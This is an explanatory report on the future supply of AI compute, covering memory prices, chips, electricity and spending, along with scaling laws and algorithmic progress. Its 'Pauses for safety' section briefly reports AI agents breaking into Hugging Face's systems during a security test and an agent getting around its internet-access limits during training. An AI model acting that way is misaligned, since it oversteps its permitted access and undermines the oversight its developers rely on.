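The four price rises of 2026 compound to make DRAM about 5.5 times as expensive as a year earlier, though the average buyer paid less. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that the industry's revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion. A 40% rise in the average price would have increased revenue by more than that unless shipments fell. Long-term contracts with a price ceiling cover nearly half of purchases, so buyers without one faced the largest increases.

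Many of those buyers make consumer electronics. UDN reports that PC and phone makers have almost reached the limit of what they can pay. Engadget reports that prices for laptops and games consoles have risen, that PC shipments have fallen, and that Micron, one of the three large makers, has stopped selling memory directly to consumers. UDN's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂* (2026) forecasts more expensive phones and PCs with less storage in 2027, because manufacturers are running out of cheap stock.

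Makers of AI chips have started to economise on memory too. Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of 8 HBM dies instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, its next large GPU. Each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same supply of dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. ITHome reports that the shorter stacks would cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit, since every stack needs its own base die. A GPU with less memory can also serve fewer users at once.

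### How long the memory shortage may last

SK hynix (2026), the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because new plants take years to build and the newest manufacturing processes are hard to run. Root.cz (2026) reports that one of the company's new plants, costing $13 billion, will open only in 2030. SK hynix has long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. It told investors that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), though this includes orders still under negotiation.

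TrendForce expects memory prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, or from the last quarter of 2027 in its pessimistic case. It cites weak sales of consumer electronics, lower orders from Chinese cloud companies and new factories that will open by 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, 2026). The chief executive of Acer, a large buyer of memory, has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins.

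SK hynix has an obvious interest in its own forecast, since it earned an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026 and customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts. TrendForce sells no memory, but its prediction also deserves some caution because prices rose faster than forecasters expected in both late 2025 and the spring of 2026. SK hynix also says that customers want more than twice what it can supply. That figure probably overstates real demand, because buyers in a shortage often order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers. SK hynix responds that its contracts require deposits (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

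### Chip fabrication and packaging

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, also joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a packaging step called CoWoS. In 2024, the supply of packaging and HBM limited the output of AI chips much more than the supply of processors did. Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s, the upper estimate for that year's shipments, would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of chip.

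TSMC has since enlarged its packaging plants. It could package about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 and expected to reach about 34,000 a month by December 2024. It planned to increase capacity by a further 60% a year through 2026. If it kept to that plan, it can now package about 87,000 a month.

The supply of AI chips has grown at least as fast as Epoch AI expected. In 2024 it projected 30 to 100% more processor dies each year. It has since found that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each chip gets about 1.4 times faster every year, as the chips in large training runs have, the number sold must have grown by nearly 80% a year. The number of dies has probably grown faster, since Nvidia's newer GPUs each contain two large ones.

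Processor wafers could soon run short as well. Buyers bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and 2.5-fold growth would raise that to about 33 million in 2026. If the 2026 chips needed as many wafers per unit of compute as the H100, they would use about four fifths of the capacity that Epoch AI counted in 2024. The true share is smaller, because newer chips provide more compute per wafer and TSMC has expanded, but AI chips' share of TSMC's output is clearly no longer negligible. TSMC would need new plants to support much more growth.

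### Electricity

Epoch AI estimates that one H100 needs 1,700 watts, including its share of the CPUs, network and cooling, so a cluster of 16,000 H100s like the one that trained Llama 3.1 needs 27 megawatts. All US data centres used an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2024, mostly for work unrelated to AI. This was roughly 4% of the electricity the country generated. A later Epoch AI estimate puts the capacity of US AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts.

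Power stations cost much less than the chips they supply. At $30,000 each, H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they need, while a gas power station costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but connecting them takes longer. In 2024, a new US power plant waited about five years on average for its grid connection, a transmission line took about ten years to complete, and a new transformer could take two years to arrive.

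Developers can avoid part of the wait by building next to a power station. Amazon agreed to buy up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for an adjoining data centre, and two utilities objected that this would let it avoid paying its share of grid costs. Local opposition has also become a political problem. Tom's Hardware reports that data-centre measures suffered heavy losses in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and TrendForce expects more restrictive policies to slow construction by 2028.

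### Building time

Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years. Edelman and Ho (2025) argue in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that the lead time, from planning a project to using it, will get longer as projects grow, which will slow the growth of compute. They estimate the lead time for each scale of investment.

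| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

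From the top of the table to the bottom, investment grows about ten-thousandfold and lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

Longer lead times slow investment because nobody knows how much money a much larger model will earn. Edelman and Ho expect investors to raise spending in steps of about ten times, and to wait for the revenue from each step before they fund the next. Longer lead times delay that revenue at every step, so the delays add up. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a developer would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The added delays would push that to around 2035.

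The five-year delay would be much shorter if investors committed to the next step while the last was still under construction. Edelman and Ho concede that builders can sometimes move fast, as when xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. They are also unsure of the size of the effect. Their main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but near the end of the article they use eight months and call four months plausible.

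So far spending has sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president testified to $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. But much of this growth came from renting compute, which developers can do quickly even when the deals are worth billions of dollars. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had already built, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Edelman and Ho's lead times will matter more once developers have rented most of the existing compute.

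### Money and the risk of overbuilding

Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI's article. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it takes up most of the operating profit of the large cloud companies. They can't raise spending much faster than profits for long without borrowing or raising money from outside investors.

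Part of the growth in spending comes from higher memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the capital spending of large cloud companies will rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory will take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 of capital spending in 2025, they would spend about $105 on everything except memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027. The whole 50% increase would go to memory, mostly to cover higher prices. TrendForce made this forecast in August and cut its estimate of 2027 memory sales in November, so 68% is probably too high. But spending is clearly a poor measure of how much compute the companies are adding.

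Announced projects are a poor guide to future supply. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, more than twice the country's peak demand, and data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the increase. In a TechRadar opinion piece, the chief technology officer of the broker EXANTE explains that developers apply early and in several places, for more than they need, because a connection takes years to get and costs little to request. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has proposed fees and proof of financing to remove the speculative applications. Until they are removed, planners can learn very little from the size of the queue about how many data centres companies will build.

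Some demand for hardware also depends on the suppliers' own money. Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, but the companies had not completed the agreement by December 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia may reduce its funding for smaller cloud companies, which would lower their orders for chips and memory.

Memory makers recently went through a glut. SK hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in 2023, when prices collapsed, but made 83 trillion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) warns that the current expansion could end in overcapacity again. A glut would make compute cheaper for a time, but would reduce supply later, when investors who had lost money refused to pay for the next round of factories.

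### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI worked out the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
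| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delays between chips | batches of 60 million tokens or more | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking these limits together, Epoch AI judged that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. This matched the trend at the time: the largest run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by about 4,000. The estimate does not cover whether anyone would pay for the cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

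The power estimate scales up from Llama 3.1, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts in training. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama 3.1's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

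Epoch AI's assumption that efficiency would improve eightfold by 2030 now looks too cautious. NVIDIA's plan for a Rubin site allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, so each kilowatt provides 7 quadrillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, about 12 times what an H100 site gets from a kilowatt at 16 bits. Nearly all of the gain beyond Epoch AI's assumption comes from the number format, because Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and Epoch AI had allowed for a factor of two. If programs reached the same share of Rubin's peak speed as they do of the H100's, the 2030 run would need about 4 gigawatts. That is harder on Rubin because its memory bandwidth has grown less than its 8-bit speed.

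Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts of power by 2030, of which one training run might use about a quarter. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a total in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If it succeeds, it will have at least a third of what Epoch AI expected for the whole country in 2030. That power would be spread over many sites and also used to serve users, but electricity looks like less of a limit than it did in 2024, as long as the grid can connect the planned sites.

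The run would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as all companies had sold by the end of 2025. At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, these chips would finish it in just under six months. Epoch AI assumed that one developer would hold 10 to 40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of them for training. This is too generous, because OpenAI held 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, and in 2024 only a minority of its R&D compute went into the final training runs of released models.

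Suppose a developer holds 12% of all chips and uses 30% of them for one training run. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers will have bought about 840 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and the run could use 30 million. If sales stay at their 2026 level, the total will be about 150 million, and the run could use only 5 million. The 2030 estimate therefore holds if chip sales keep growing quickly. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, 2.5-fold growth in sales requires spending to rise about 1.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to nearly $5 trillion in 2029.

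Epoch AI was least certain about data. It estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, 30 times as much as the largest known training set. A model trained on all of it could also have 30 times as many parameters, which would take 900 times as much compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video would raise that limit. The estimate left out text written by AI models, which is the main material of reinforcement learning and a growing part of training. *Slowdown After 2028*, a more pessimistic forum post, argues that natural text will run out around 2027 to 2029 and that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly than now.

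Training time is also close to a limit. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that the longest runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029). Its more recent report, *AI in 2030*, still finds that compute can keep growing at its current pace until 2030. The report lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

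### When the largest run catches up with the supply of chips

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year and the computing power of new chips 2.5-fold. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of each year's new capacity doubles every year:

share after *n* years = starting share × (5 ÷ 2.5)ⁿ

If the largest training run started with 1% of the compute from new chips, its share would reach 100% after 6.6 years. The true starting share was probably smaller. The 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025 could do about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year at a third of their peak 16-bit speed. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 0.4% of that. No run could use all new chips, so the table also gives the time until the largest run uses a quarter of them.

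| Starting share | Growth of the largest run | Years to reach 25% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5× a year | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.4% | 5× a year | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.4% | 3.6× a year | 11 | 15 |

The last row excludes growth from longer runs, about 1.4× a year, which lowers the rate from 5× to about 3.6×. If runs stop getting longer and developers don't add chips faster to compensate, the largest run would grow from 0.4% of new capacity in 2025 to a quarter around 2036 and all of it around 2040.

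Developers have room to grow in the meantime because they use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | somewhat under half of Google's 4 million |
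| Meta's frontier laboratory | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million |

The rest of the world's compute runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open models and scientific software. OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid the current users for part of this compute, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

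After that, the companies could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling its compute, the industry would have to nearly triple its spending every year, even with chip performance per dollar improving 49% annually. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Without that growth, compute would still increase, because a constant budget buys new and better chips every year.

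### Pauses for safety

Models of compute supply do not account for developers that have chips and decide not to use them, as several did in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

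Short pauses in training barely change the trend. At fivefold growth a year, a two-week delay reduces the size of the largest training run at any later date by about 6%, a three-month delay by a third, and a one-year delay by 80%. A developer can also use the idle chips to serve customers, and train on newer ones when it resumes. Pauses would matter as much as a shortage of chips if they became long or frequent, or if governments required them.

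## How compute translates into capability

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. They help developers estimate what more compute will achieve and plan large training runs from the results of small ones. Forecasters also use these formulas, but the formulas predict only how well a model guesses the next token. The effect of better next-token prediction on useful skills is much less certain.

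### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 2 means a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

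The loss fell smoothly as the models, datasets and budgets grew. When only one of these held a model back, the results fitted a simple power law:

loss = (constant ÷ quantity)^exponent

| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss after doubling | Fall in loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Training compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

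Adding compute lowers the loss only slightly, but the trend held over eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. Other choices mattered little. For example, changing the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed changed the loss by only a few percent.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that, for the best use of a compute budget, model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd, because the table gives data the larger exponent. The split favors model size because a larger model learns more from each token and so needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

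Developers followed the advice. After GPT-3, DeepMind built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Neither model was trained on more tokens than GPT-3.

### Hoffmann's formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Their formula for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens is

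loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that no model can remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The middle term comes from the model's limited size, and the last term from its limited training data. When one of those two terms is much larger than the other, the developer has spent too little of the budget on reducing it. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as many tokens.

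Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, which noticeably reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, whatever the length of training, so losses taken partway through a run were worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. This made the short runs that suit small budgets look worse than they should have, so the best model size seemed to rise too quickly with the budget. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

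To test the new rule, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, which may explain part of the gap. The team could compare only these two runs at that size, but other researchers have since found similar proportions.

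The published constants were less reliable than the rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt part of the data from the positions and colours of the points in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again:

loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ *N*^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ *D*^0.366

The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The new ones imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla and DeepMind's two other methods. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the published error ranges were so narrow that they would have required 600,000 training runs. One of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed that the original constants were off because the fitting software had stopped too early.

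### What it takes to halve the error

If a developer splits the compute budget optimally between parameters and data, the two removable terms shrink at the same rate. The removable error is then inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ ÷ (α + β), where α is the exponent for parameters and β the exponent for data. With Hoffmann's constants, that power is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or 0.154, so halving the removable error takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.154), or about 90 times as much compute. With the corrected constants, the power is 0.178 and the multiple is about 49. If compute grew fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, developers would halve the removable error every 2.4 to 2.8 years.

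For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is removable. A run with 49 times the compute would use about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Measured this way, the gain looks small, because the loss would fall only to 1.90 and the typical probability of the correct token would rise only from 13.9% to 15.0%.

A ratio of twenty tokens per parameter minimizes only the compute used for training. A developer that expects many users may prefer a smaller model, which uses less compute each time it runs. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but each answer would take half as much.

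### From prediction error to skill

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text are either easy or impossible to guess, and only a few depend on getting an argument or a calculation right. Errors also compound in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step problem without error about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

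Scores on tests also rise unevenly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the score of a model on a test with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a test with a slope of 4, for example, a model one unit below the test's difficulty scores 2%, a model at the same level scores 50%, and a model one unit above it scores 98%. Another unit of capability adds less than two percentage points. GPT-5 is about one unit above the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so a generation of progress can barely change the score on a test that is too easy or too hard.

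Chinchilla's results show that loss and skill are only loosely connected. It predicted text better than Gopher on every collection DeepMind tested, yet it did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it scored 66.7% to Gopher's 43.7% when both were given ten examples. In 2021, forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that 15 months early. Forecasters could have used a scaling law to estimate the loss of a bigger training run, but they would still have had to guess its MMLU score.

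### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Compute is not the only thing that lowers the loss. Switching from Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's costs nothing, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, calculate that for the large models of the time it cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4. Researchers call such savings algorithmic progress, although better training data also produces them. Effective compute combines the savings with the hardware:

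effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, and better methods need only a third as much compute to reach the same performance, the developer's effective compute has grown fifteenfold. The new model should perform as well as one trained with last year's methods on fifteen times last year's compute.

The gain is hard to measure. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published losses on two old collections of text, one from Wikipedia and one mostly from newspapers. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which every parameter and every token counts for more each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Extrapolating that rate over nine years gives a 22,000-fold gain, while training compute itself grew about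 a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warn that they saw no gain that large between any two models in their data.

The *Rosetta Stone* study replaces the loss with test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on one scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is what extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

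The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes many levels of performance that models have already reached and, for each level, fits a line through the models that later reached it with less and less compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on an average weighted by the author's judgement.

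| Estimate | Models | What has to stay equal | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | Loss on two sets of text | 3× | 1.8 to 5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Best model at each date | Capability across 38 tests | 6× | 1 to 50× |
| MIRI | 2023 to 2025 | Score on an index of recent tests | 16 to 60× | 2 to 200× (for the author's forecast of 20×) |

### Why the estimates differ

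The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while most of the models behind MIRI's estimate also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning, which raise test scores without making the models better at predicting ordinary text. MIRI's estimate also includes the compute needed to catch up with existing models. A follower can copy published methods and can train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the BERT model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute. But someone must train the larger model first, so distillation does little to raise the best performance in the world.

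Newer models are also more likely to have trained on questions resembling those in the tests. Many of them also reason at length before answering, which uses compute that isn't counted as training compute. For both reasons, the training compute needed to reach a given test score has fallen by more than better methods alone would explain.

When few models reach each level of performance, comparing a single pair can give an absurd estimate of progress in training efficiency. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this example to show the weakness of fitting lines to a handful of models.

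The statistical approach also has a weakness, because the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth far too fast or too slow. After updating the data, Epoch AI now gives a range of 1.5 to 64× for the 2024 estimate, which is too wide to rule out MIRI's median. Estimates also vary between the Llama families. The first two give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because its larger versions gained less from their extra compute and the formula counts the difference as better methods.

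*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, notes that the 2024 figure agrees with a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and with an estimate of about 3× from a study of falling prices. A researcher who worked on the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch AI article now puts the total, including the later stages of training, at around 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50×. A gain of several times a year is well supported, but the exact number isn't, and the difference between 3× and 10× a year compounds to a factor of about 400 over five years.

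### Whether better methods need more compute

Effective compute treats hardware and methods as separate factors, as if methods would keep improving at the same rate with no growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, based on experiments with transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 1/26 as much. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, about the compute of the largest runs in 2020, all the improvements together would make training more than 20,000× as efficient. The transformer would supply 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and Hoffmann's new proportions of model size to training data would supply most of the rest.

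On this account, researchers found a few very good ideas whose benefits grew as developers scaled up. A developer whose compute stopped growing would therefore also make less algorithmic progress. But the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000× estimate depends on extending the lines by another five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study assumes that the transformer lowers reducible error by the same percentage at every scale, and it estimates the gain from the transformer at only about 7×.

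Compute also limits the search for new ideas. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so researchers have to test them in expensive runs. Some ideas would have failed if researchers had tried them earlier. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

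The question matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Economists who study this estimate how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above 1, improvements in AI could speed up research enough to produce still faster improvements without new hardware. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. They assume that efficiency improves 3× a year, so a faster rate would raise them, but they would fall if some of the gains attributed to research came from larger training runs. A writer for Epoch AI who looked into the matter now thinks this kind of acceleration is less likely than he had believed, though still possible.

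Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. The article attributes this mainly to better data, such as text that developers filter or generate to teach particular skills. If this is right, AI researchers could make progress by building better training data, with less need for very large experiments.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, developers have also used compute for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked and for longer reasoning at inference. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and using more tokens can improve the answer.

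In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published with its models to compare the returns on compute used for reinforcement learning and for reasoning. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, o1's score rose from roughly 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much compute to reason, but only from 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. A 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, from the start of o1's training to the end of its successor o3's, raised the score from about 26% to 88%. In general, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brought the same improvement as using about three times as many reasoning tokens.

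Reinforcement learning yields weak returns on compute partly because a model learns little from each attempt. In pre-training, every token provides a correction, while in reinforcement learning a long answer may receive only a grade of right or wrong. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

Increasing it was still worthwhile at first because developers began with so little. The table shows what each tenfold increase costs when pre-training stays the same.

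| Reinforcement learning as a multiple of pre-training compute | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Each row gives about the same improvement. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind.

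Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. He also estimated that achieving one such step through reinforcement learning would now require a millionfold increase in its compute. This figure is much weaker than the others. It multiplies the ratio from OpenAI's charts by an estimate of how much training compute can substitute for inference compute, which comes partly from experiments on board games. It also assumes that training methods won't change, although Epoch AI cites experiments in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms made the returns steeper.

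### Whether the cost will slow progress

Ord concludes that longer reasoning will be the only practical way left to turn compute into better performance, and that its cost will be a serious obstacle. A developer pays for training once but for reasoning tokens every time someone uses the model. If a new level of skill takes 30 times as many tokens, every answer at that level costs 30 times as much. He expected cheap reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, and further progress to be much harder.

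Epoch AI's figures suggest a less severe squeeze, because the cost of any fixed level of performance keeps falling. If each year algorithms make a task 3× cheaper and chips give 1.49 times the performance per dollar, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, and an answer that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in about three years. The newest capabilities would still be expensive when they first appear, so Ord's argument applies better to how soon people will use them widely than to whether developers can demonstrate them.

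Results since Ord wrote do not show a slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method of the *Rosetta Stone* study to a growing set of test results. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the top score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A year of steady progress is weak evidence against Ord's view, since he had allowed for another jump or two.

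The gap between 14 and 6 points doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Developers have put their best data and most of their effort into reasoning models, which may be why the others improved slowly. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, several months before o1. But in simulated data with no change of speed, their method still reported one 38% of the time.

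The index also does not show how much of the progress comes from training compute. On the original scale of the *Rosetta Stone* study, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. With the average *k* of 0.168, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, about half of that gain. The share is about a third with the value of *k* from Llama 3.1 and nearly three fifths with the value from Llama 2.

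## Forecasts that estimate the compute needed for human-level AI

Test scores rise with compute, but no point on a chart of scores marks where a model could do most of the work that people do. Some forecasters therefore estimate how much training compute would be enough for such a system. They then project how much a developer will be able to afford each year, and their forecast is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount:

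years to wait = log (required compute ÷ affordable compute today) ÷ log (growth per year)

If human-level AI requires 100,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, reaching that amount would take 5 years if compute grows tenfold a year and about 13 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. A tenfold error in the estimated requirement would shift the date by one year in the first case and two and a half years in the second.

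### Early estimates from the brain

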